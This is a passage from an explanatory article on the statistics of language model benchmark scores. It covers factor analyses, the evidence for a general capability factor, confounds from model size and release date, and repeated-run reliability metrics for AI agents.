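Ilić then worked with the psychologist Gilles Gignac on a more careful version of the leaderboard study. They started with 3,862 models, many of them slight variations of others. They removed models with nearly identical scores, then those that had disappeared from the site, and finally those with similar names and the same size, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from a standard classification of human abilities: fluid reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73.

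Their planned model had a general factor at the top, the four abilities below it, and the tests at the bottom. It failed because the estimates gave two of the four abilities a negative leftover variance, which is impossible because a variance is an average of squares. The authors then explored the data without a fixed plan. Neither the one-factor model nor a model with two factors, which correlated at 0.78, fitted well.

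Next, they fitted a bifactor model to the same data, with a general factor for all 12 tests and a narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading. They also let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. Two of the pairs were very highly correlated: European and US history (0.97), and Winogrande and HellaSwag (0.95), which both ask the model to complete everyday sentences. They added the third pair, two sets of math questions, after the fit statistics suggested it.

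With these changes, the comparative fit index rose to 0.984. One measure of misfit, at 0.089, remained slightly above the authors' limit of 0.08, but they accepted the model because another measure was very low. Because the model was adjusted to fit these scores, its good fit is weaker evidence for the structure than a successful prediction of new scores would have been. The finding of a strong general factor is safer, since it follows from the high correlations and doesn't depend on the details of the model.

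The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Loadings ran from 0.64 to 0.96, with the highest for a combination of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions. The authors also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This is the share of the variance in the total score, over all the tests together, that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

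In the earlier example of reading, algebra and coding, the loadings were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The square of their sum is 4.41, and the variance of the total is 5.92 (3 for the tests themselves, plus twice the sum of their correlations). Dividing the first by the second gives an omega hierarchical of 0.74. The factor explained only 50% of the variance in the separate tests. Omega hierarchical is higher because the tests' peculiarities partly cancel out in the total. With 12 tests that all load at 0.7 and no narrower factors, omega hierarchical would be 0.92, although the factor would still explain only 49% of the variance in each test.

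A value of 0.94 therefore means that the total score measures the general factor very well, though the individual tests may still measure much else. For people, values are usually in the mid to high 0.80s.

Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests were narrower than a full human intelligence battery and may have inflated the factor. None involved spatial reasoning, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were close to one test counted three times. But similarity may not fully explain these high correlations, because verbal tests in the Wechsler scales also resemble one another, yet correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

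### Newer models and other kinds of test

In a later study of more recent models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Haznitrama and colleagues see this partly as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

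They therefore built a new benchmark, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use on people, and tried it on ten models. The models' average scores on it correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, in which the model completes a visual pattern from a set of choices, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmark averages. This could reflect an ability that the general factor misses, but with only ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68.

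In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed a wider range of tests, including video questions, computer games and office work. The first principal component, whose weights were all positive, explained only about half the variance. A second component was on the borderline of what parallel analysis would keep. Its weights were positive for agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative for tests of vision and some very hard math problems.

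The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that this pattern reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. If so, developers can deliberately shape a model's profile to some extent.

Many scores were also missing, because no company or tester runs every benchmark on every model. Epoch AI filled in each missing score with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. This is reasonable, but it can hide a model's unusual strengths and weaknesses, since the estimates come from models that resemble it on the other tests.

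#### Comparing six structures

The studies described so far mostly analyzed total scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 entries on a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six benchmarks. The study repeatedly drew small sets of questions and fitted six structures to each set. In the table, misfit is the root mean square error of approximation (lower is better). Prediction is the chance that a structure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, among answers held back from the fitting, where guessing would give 0.50.

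| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor above six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: one general, six unrelated narrower factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated narrower factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor model, which does well on both measures. The model with correlated narrower factors fits slightly better but predicts much worse, a sign that it has fitted chance patterns. The six unrelated factors predict individual answers as well as the bifactor model does, but they can't account for correlations between benchmarks, which require a general factor.

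The narrower factors also capture some information that the general factor does not. With the general factor held constant, instruction tuning was associated with higher scores on the factor for IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and lower scores on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The second association was much less stable.

The benchmarks' names only partly indicate what the questions have in common. When the authors assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Under all six structures, some pairs of questions were more closely related than the factors could explain.

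#### Humanity's Last Exam

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, looked for separate subject factors in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions across many subjects. They kept 29 models and 428 multiple-choice questions, after dropping 85 questions that no model answered correctly. They had too few models for the number of questions to run a conventional factor analysis, so they fitted an item response model with one ability and calculated an omega hierarchical of 0.998. From this and other checks, they concluded that the exam measures a single reasoning factor.

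The figure of 0.998 is not evidence for that conclusion, because of how the authors calculated it. They turned each question's discrimination into a loading λ and used this formula:

ω_h = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)]

The denominator has no term for narrower factors, so the formula treats everything outside the general factor as noise specific to one question. Over hundreds of questions, that noise almost disappears from the total. If every loading were only 0.2, and the general factor therefore explained 4% of the variance in each question, the result would still be 0.95.

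The formula also can't detect a second ability. Suppose half the 428 questions depend on one ability, with loadings of 0.8, and the other half depend just as strongly on a second, unrelated ability. A one-factor model might capture only the first ability and give the other questions loadings of zero. The formula would then return 0.99, although the factor would account for only half the variance in the total score.

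The other checks are more informative. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the first three principal components of the questions. After the correlations that a general factor would produce were subtracted, questions from the same subject were no more closely related than questions from different subjects. This suggests that a model's separate scores for subjects such as biology and math add little information beyond its overall score on this exam. The questions could still group in other ways, such as by whether they need a remembered fact or a long calculation. The average score was also just 17% on questions with 2 to 21 options, so many correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

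#### A general factor in creative tasks

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found one dominant factor even in creative work, where separate talents might seem most likely. In *AGC-Bench*, they tested 83 models on 67 sets of text tasks and averaged the results into six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humor. The dominant factor had an eigenvalue of 4.89, and no other was above 0.47. It explained 81.5% of the variance, with loadings from 0.87 to 0.94.

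Language models acted as judges for 24 of the task sets, so the scoring method might have produced the factor. But the area scores were about as closely related on the judged tasks alone as on all tasks, and only slightly less so on the tasks scored by a formula.

They also asked whether creativity was distinct from general capability. Overall creativity scores correlated at 0.55 with a test of reasoning about scrambled alphabets, and at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Measurement error could partly explain why these correlations are below 1. If the creativity scores had a score reliability of 0.96 and MMLU-Pro one of 0.80, Spearman's correction would raise 0.62 to 0.71, and creativity would still be distinct from what MMLU-Pro measures. But each comparison uses only one test, and a general factor drawn from many benchmarks could correlate more strongly with creativity.

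### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Scores analyzed | Method | Factors kept | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 tests | Factor analysis | 1 | 85% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis | 3, correlated | 33% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | Components | 3 | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Bifactor | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% |
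| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | Components | 1, and a borderline second | About 50% |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | Bifactor | 1 general, 6 narrower | Not given |
| Sharma and colleagues | 29 | 428 questions | Item response model | 1, assumed | Not comparable |
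| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 area averages | Eigenvalues | 1 | 82% |

**Tests.** A factor analysis can find only the abilities that its tests require. Burnell and colleagues found a language modeling factor because they included several tests of text prediction, which most of the other studies left out. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, provide a cleaner comparison because they ran the same analysis on several leaderboards. One of these, ScandEval, had scores for 199 models. The first factor's share was 88% on its eight Danish tests and 77% on all 24 of its tests, with the same number of models.

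The number of factors also depended on the rule used to count them. Holm and colleagues used parallel analysis and an older rule that keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. The two rules gave different counts for two of the five sets of scores. With parallel analysis, they found one factor in their own Danish benchmark and two in each of the other sets.

**Range of models.** A wider range of ability among the models strengthens the general factor, even if the tests don't change. Suppose each test score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated part specific to that test, and both vary equally across models. Any two tests then correlate at 0.50. If the analyst adds much weaker and stronger models until the standard deviation of the general ability doubles, the correlation rises to 0.80. If the analyst keeps only similar models and halves the standard deviation, it falls to 0.20.

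The leaderboard studies included a very wide range of models. Ilić's ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Many weak models would have been guessing on most of the exams, which would make their scores low on all of those exams. In Ilić and Gignac's study, for example, the average score on US history was 65% but the median was 79%, and the distribution was flatter than a completely even spread. This suggests that one cluster of models scored near the guessing rate and another could do the exam. Part of the general factor in these data may simply reflect the difference between these two clusters.

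**Near-duplicate models.** Many leaderboard entries are adjusted, blended or compressed versions of a few original models, so thousands of entries may contain far fewer independent cases. Replacing each model with ten copies would leave every correlation unchanged, but it would affect parallel analysis, because the random eigenvalues move closer to 1 as the number of models grows. With 12 tests, the second random eigenvalue is about 1.4 for 100 models and 1.1 for 1,000. A real second eigenvalue of 1.2 would therefore count as noise with 100 models but as a factor with 1,000, even if the 1,000 were just copies of the 100.

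The correlations can also change when some models appear in the data in many more versions than others. A hundred versions of one model that is unusually good at math could create a math factor, much as the two InstructGPT models dominate the reasoning factor in the HELM data.

Duplicates don't seem to have created the general factor, though. Ilić and Gignac ran their analysis on 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, excluding similar entries more strictly each time, and got much the same results. The drop from 85% in Ilić's first study to 66% in the second is therefore probably due more to the different tests and the bifactor model than to the removal of duplicates.

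The percentages in the table do not all measure the same thing. The general factor in Ilić and Gignac's bifactor model explains 66% of the variance, but the first principal component of their data would explain at least 75%, because their 12 tests have an average correlation of 0.73. The 33% from Burnell and colleagues is lower partly because their method divides the shared variance among three factors. As calculated above, the first component of their data would explain at least 58%.

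Authors also divide by different totals when they calculate the share of variance explained. In their Danish data, Holm and colleagues report 75% for the first principal component but 93% for the first factor. The 93% is a share of the variance that all the factors explain together, which excludes variance specific to each test. Dividing the first factor's eigenvalue, 5.9, by the number of tests, eight, gives 74%.

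Averaging cancels out much of what is specific to a single task, so broad averages correlate more strongly than the tasks they contain. Beaty and colleagues put about 11 sets of tasks into each area on average. If all 67 sets correlated with one another at just 0.24, averages of 11 would correlate at about 0.78. The first component would then explain about 81% of the variance in the averages, but only 25% of the variance in the 67 separate sets. The real correlations between the sets surely vary, but the example shows how much averaging can matter.

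The same effect explains why a general factor usually looks weaker in single questions than in whole benchmarks. The right level depends on what is being predicted. The area scores are reliable for predicting a model's average over many creative tasks, but much less useful for predicting its performance on one particular kind of task.

### One result for each model and test

All these analyses use a single result for each model on each test or question. Sharma and colleagues collected one answer per question and note that their estimates leave out variation within a model. Holm and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely next piece of text, which suppresses most differences between runs. Their website also shows how well the models' probabilities match actual results, which is part of reliability, but they left this out of the factor analysis. Epoch AI combined results from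 different reasoning settings and kept the highest.

Haznitrama and colleagues repeated some of their own tests, outside the factor analysis. In one, the model searches for tokens hidden in boxes, with a full record of its earlier moves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took an easy picture version three times under identical conditions. It averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38 between runs. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score on all three runs of that version, but on a harder one it averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.24. In a table with one score per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro would look the same as a model that scored 0.41 every time.

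A table like that can't yield a separate factor for reliability, but reliability may still affect the general factor, as in Hernández-Orallo's example of error-prone copies of one perfect system. The 50 to 85% that these studies report could therefore partly reflect how often models make errors on tasks they can do.

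## What produces the general factor

A general factor describes a pattern of correlations but doesn't explain it. Models that do well on one test may do well on others because they have more of some single ability. They may also do so because they are bigger or newer, or because their developers used similar training text and aimed at the same benchmarks. Psychologists have argued about a similar question in people for more than a century.

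### Theories with and without a common cause

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause the pattern. Spearman thought of this capacity as a "mental energy", and Jensen later proposed that it was the speed or efficiency of the brain. The pattern is well established, but several theories explain it without a single capacity.

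The oldest is Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916. Suppose the mind has a huge number of small, unrelated processes that vary equally across people, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses a share p₁ of the processes and another uses a share p₂, the two have about p₁p₂ in common, and their scores correlate at

r = p₁p₂ / √(p₁p₂) = √p₁ × √p₂

If each test uses a random sample of many independent processes, the expected correlation between two tests is the square root of one test's share of the processes times the square root of the other's. This has the same form as the one-factor model, where a correlation is the product of two loadings, so factor analysis would find a general factor even if no process were common to all the tests. Two tests that each use half the processes would correlate at 0.50, which is about the average correlation between tests in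 humans. To reach the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found in language models, each test would have to use about 73% of the processes.

According to process overlap theory (Kovacs and Conway, 2016), most tests require certain general processes, such as keeping several things in mind, and a weakness in these causes failures even in someone with good specialized skills. In the mutualism theory of van der Maas and colleagues (2006), abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. For example, a child who reads more learns more words, which makes further reading easier.

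For language models, these theories make different predictions about what happens when a model changes:

- If a single capacity causes the correlations, raising it should raise every score in proportion to that test's loading.
- Under sampling, improving one process should help only the tests that use it.
- Under process overlap, damaging one widely used process, such as keeping track of a long text, should lower scores on tests that seem to have nothing in common.
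- Under mutualism, correlations should be weak early in training and grow stronger, and training on one skill should gradually improve others.

Leaderboards record the scores of finished models, so they can't test these predictions. They can show how strongly the general factor correlates with measurable properties such as a model's size or release date.

### Model size

Ilić and Gignac had usable parameter counts for 577 models. Size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, or 0.62 by rank. Squaring these figures suggests that size accounts for about 30 to 40% of the differences between models on the factor. Most of the gain in factor scores came below 10 billion parameters.

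*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) covers 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The logarithm of model size explained 52% of the variance in scores on "Ruin names", where the task is to spot a joke made by altering a name. It explained only 12% on "Web of lies", where the task is to work out who is telling the truth. After Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

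Parameter count alone can't explain an average correlation of 0.64. If size were the only thing two puzzle sets had in common, their correlation would be the product of each one's correlation with size. Two sets as closely tied to size as "Ruin names" would correlate at √0.52 × √0.52, or 0.52, and "Ruin names" and "Web of lies" would correlate at 0.25. But parameter count is only a rough measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training text, so a better measure would probably explain more.

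Model size also affects some abilities more than others. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that size explained about 81% of the variance in factual knowledge but only about 50% in linguistic competence, and that knowledge improved twice as fast as linguistic competence as models grew. A single ability could still produce this difference if the language tests had lower loadings on it. The bifactor model gives clearer evidence. Its narrower factor, for knowledge and reading, is uncorrelated with the general factor by design, yet Ilić and Gignac found a rank correlation of 0.42 between that factor and size. Larger models therefore seem to have an advantage in knowledge beyond what their higher general ability explains.

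### The structured capabilities model

Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis can make size look like an ability. If size affects scores on most tests and the analyst leaves it out of the model, the first factor will absorb its effect. In an ordinary analysis of the 19 puzzle sets, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together. Size explained 47% of the variance in that factor.

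The structured capabilities model puts size in explicitly. It has two stages, in which size informs capabilities and capabilities inform scores:

capability k: fₖ = wₖ log n + δₖ

score on test i: yᵢ = λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + … + εᵢ

Here n is the number of parameters, and wₖ is how strongly capability k grows with size. The term δₖ is how far a model is above or below the level expected for its size. The symbols λ and ε mean the same as in ordinary factor analysis.

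Kearns also transforms the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. If B is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing, the transformed score is, apart from two constants, log[(B − c)/(1 − B)]. On a four-option test, a score of 62.5%, halfway between guessing and perfect, becomes zero. The transformation widens the differences between models near guessing and near perfect accuracy, which ordinary percentages compress.

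With both changes, no single factor dominated. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor found in the earlier studies is "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

The results don't support a conclusion that strong. Kearns also fitted a version with transformed scores but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore split the dominant factor before size was added to the model. The capabilities also still share variance after the split. In the full model, size explains 38% of the variance in the first capability and 55% in the second. That alone would make the two correlate at about 0.46, so a general factor could reappear in a factor analysis of the capabilities themselves.

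Including size improved two measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity, although the comparative fit index was slightly worse (0.978, against 0.984 without size). The improvement shows that an AI model's size helps account for its scores, but the general factor may still reflect more than size.

The prediction test is more informative. Kearns left out one puzzle set at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing set to estimate how those scores depended on the capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. Averaged over the 19 sets, the squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' principal-component method and 3.56 for size alone.

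The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One set, about working out when a person could have done something, accounted for 70% of the gap between their averages. Both methods beat size alone by a much larger margin. Scores on other puzzles therefore contain much information about a model that its parameter count does not, which is hard to explain if the general factor is only size.

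### Release date

Developers of leading models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so studies of those models use release dates instead. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can make scores correlate.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 well-known models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to releases in late 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half the scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations among them were positive, with an average of 0.82. The main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks:

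- MMLU, the set of exams in 57 subjects
- GSM8K, grade-school math problems
- MATH, competition math problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions

The first principal component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. All ten correlations among these residuals were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the remaining variance. Parallel analysis retained only that component.

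Progress has not followed a straight line, so some of the trend may remain in the 77%. But if newer models do better because they have more of a general ability, subtracting the effect of date also subtracts some of the ability the analysis is meant to measure.

A larger and more recent dataset gives a similar result with more uncertainty. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which had 96 entries with scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks. One model could appear several times with different reasoning settings. The first principal component explained 79% of the variance, and release date explained about half the variance in the leading factor.

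Zhu measured the general factor's dominance by extracting three factors, although parallel analysis supported only one. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the three explained, and 59.6% after adjusting for date. The 95% interval for this change ran from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the true effect could be zero. With one entry per model, the drop was 24 points. Parallel analysis still supported one factor after the adjustment. Date therefore accounts for some of the general factor, but in both studies a strong factor remains when models are compared with others of their time.

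### Whether the factor is breaking up

Krakauer claims that the general factor rose and then fell. The analysis divides the models into four periods and uses four of the five benchmarks, excluding GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Relative spread of ability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 0.53 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 1 |
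| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.55 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 0.29 |

Krakauer attributes the peak to every company following the same recipe of larger models and more data. The decline would then reflect specialization, as some companies built models that reason at length before answering and others tuned theirs for code or tool use.

A narrower range of ability would produce the same decline. The last column of the table gives the spread of general ability, relative to the second period, that would produce each average correlation if nothing else changed. These values assume, as in the earlier example, that each score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated part specific to the test. A spread about half as wide would lower the correlation from 0.90 to 0.73.

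The range probably did narrow. The second period lasted 13 months and the third only six. On Krakauer's 0-to-100 scale of general ability, the second period includes Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 and GPT-4 at 58. In the third, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both score 100. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third, which left less room for strong models to differ. Spearman's law of diminishing returns has the same alternative explanation.

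Krakauer argues that the decline can't come from the time trend, since little changes within a six-month period. But a narrow range lowers correlations whether or not there is a trend, and little progress within a period can make the range narrow.

There are also too few models to establish a decline. For any one pair of tests, the difference between a correlation of 0.90 among eight models and 0.73 among seven is less than one standard error. The figure for the last period is even weaker evidence because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period to remove any real correlation, the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce a share that high more often.

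The last period's second eigenvalue was above 1, which is unremarkable with so few models, although Krakauer takes it as a hint of a second factor. Four models can produce at most three components with any variance, and with four tests, those three eigenvalues must average 1.33. Krakauer's parallel analysis could not include this period, and it never kept a second component in the seven analyses it did cover.

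Another analysis added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component at each step. On the four benchmarks, its share of the variance stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. This doesn't rule out a recent change, because the early models stay in the data and keep the range of ability wide. To determine whether there was one, researchers would need many models from each period, with a similar spread of ability in each.

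#### What remains after removing the first component

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which Krakauer calls a reasoning group, correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval, which he calls an execution group, correlated at 0.53. MMLU belonged to neither group. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, including −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a trade-off in which a model that gains one capability loses some of another.

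Most of the negative correlation comes from the arithmetic. When all tests load equally, the first component is proportional to the sum of the scores. Subtracting that component leaves remainders that add up to zero for every model, so a model that is above zero on one test must be below zero on another. If the remainders for p tests vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/(p − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. The five loadings were nearly equal, and the observed average was −0.24.

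The arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs correlate positively, so the two groups could still be real. They also appear when only the time trend is removed from the data, with GSM8K and HumanEval correlating at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86. But in the same data, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, which are supposed to be opposites, correlate at 0.47. Models that score well for their date on one tend to score well on the other, which is not what we would expect from a trade-off.

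The reasoning group was also unstable. Its correlation after removal of the first component fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, with seven models in each. The drop might reflect specialization, as Krakauer suggests, or just the small samples.

### Training data and benchmark tuning

Krakauer names two further explanations without testing them: models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies build them with known benchmarks in mind.

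Text that all developers used in the same amounts could raise every score without producing a general factor, because correlations depend only on differences between models. The same applies to the transformer, which nearly all language models use. Training data can contribute to the factor when models differ in its amount or quality. A developer with better textbooks, news archives and code could produce a model that is ahead in science, history and programming because it learned more about each.

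Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model to the Open LLM Leaderboard accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture or type of tuning did. Differences in training data may explain part of this, but the submitter's identity also reflects how well contributors documented their models and whether those models later disappeared from the site, so the 9% can't be read as the effect of data.

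Tuning models to benchmarks could raise or lower the correlations between scores. A company that prepares its model for every popular test will raise all its scores together, which strengthens the general factor. If companies prepare for different tests, each model gets its own pattern of inflated scores, and the factor weakens.

One experiment points to the second effect. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) briefly trained every model on a benchmark's own questions before testing it. Before this training, the math benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA ranked the models quite differently. Afterward, the two rankings agreed much more closely, so unequal familiarity with the tests had been hiding some of that agreement. The result doesn't show whether equal training would also raise the correlation between different subjects, such as math and law.

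Size, date and uneven preparation therefore all affect the correlations, but none of them has fully explained the general factor. What remains could be a single ability or many separate improvements that better-trained models tend to have together. Thomson's formula shows why we can't tell which from correlations alone. Telling them apart would require changing one process inside a model, or following a model through training, and seeing which scores change.

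### What the factor implies about one system

When the general factor is strong, a model's scores on some tests can predict how it will rank on another. Zhu held out four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, one at a time. A simple average of each model's other scores explained 77% of the variance in the held-out benchmark, and using three factors raised this to 81%. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), scores on other benchmarks correctly ordered pairs of newer systems 83% of the time.

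These predictions still allow large gaps in what one system can do. If a general factor explains 66% of the variance in each test, the unexplained part has a standard deviation 0.58 times the test's own (√0.34). If scores are normally distributed, a model's score would differ from its predicted score by at least one of the test's standard deviations on about one test in twelve. Some of these gaps are predictable. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* first predicted scores from two general factors, then added a language model's guess about how each system would do on the benchmark. The guess cut the squared error by 42%, so the two factors had missed real differences between systems.

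A high factor score is only a position relative to other models, so a model can lead the field and still lack breadth.

A rising factor score doesn't show that a model has become broader either. In the earlier example, the loadings were 0.8 for reading, 0.7 for algebra and 0.6 for coding. Suppose a developer trains a model on algebra until its algebra score rises by one standard deviation, while its reading and coding scores stay the same. The usual formula for estimating factor scores would raise its estimate of the model's general ability by 0.32 standard deviations, even though the model has improved only at algebra.

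## Experiments that run the same task repeatedly

Suppose two systems both average 70% on a benchmark. The steady one solves the same 70% of tasks on every run, while the erratic one has a 70% chance of solving any task on each run. Three measures, each based on five runs of every task, distinguish the two.

| Measure | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| pass^5 | 0.70 | 0.168 |
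| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For the erratic system, which succeeds on 70% of attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%, and pass^5 is 0.7⁵, or about 16.8%. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code that comes with automatic tests, while pass^k suits work where every attempt has to succeed, such as refunding customers.

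The third measure, outcome consistency, comes from Rabanser and colleagues. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the system succeeds, and outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

Real agents fall between the two invented systems. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service work. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of single runs, but its pass^8 was 25%. With the same average, a steady system would have a pass^8 of 60% and an erratic one 1.7%.

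Systems look more consistent than they are when each task is run only a few times, because they succeed on every run of some tasks by luck. With five runs, the erratic system would score 0.33 on average instead of 0.16, and a system with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would score 0.20 instead of 0. Multiplying the score's distance from 1 by 5/4 removes this bias. The scores below are uncorrected, so they are somewhat too high, but correcting them would not change how agents rank on outcome consistency.

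### Twelve metrics

The twelve metrics of Rabanser and colleagues all run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Part | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| Consistency | Action mix | 1 minus the difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Action order | 1 minus the share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
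| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool settings change |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
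| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, among tasks that have any |

In the Brier score, c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The robustness ratios are capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under a disturbance. Princeton University's *Methodology* page specifies that the two action metrics use only successful runs, since failed runs can differ for unrelated reasons.

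The overall reliability score is

R = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Consistency is the average of the outcome score, the resource score and the mean of the two action scores. Robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score. Safety is calculated separately as 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm) and is not included in R.

### How the experiment worked

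The experiment tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second came from τ-bench, where the agent must change bookings or issue refunds for simulated airline passengers while following the airline's policy. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

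Each agent attempted each task five times. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and the researchers set it to zero where possible. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. The researchers warn that agents may be less reliable at higher temperatures, which are sometimes needed for the best accuracy.

The disturbances were fairly mild. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. One version of a question about the population of Paris ended with "latest census pls". Changes to the environment included renaming data fields and writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. For the fault test, software interrupted a fifth of tool calls with timeouts, server errors and similar failures. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of each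 run for broken rules.

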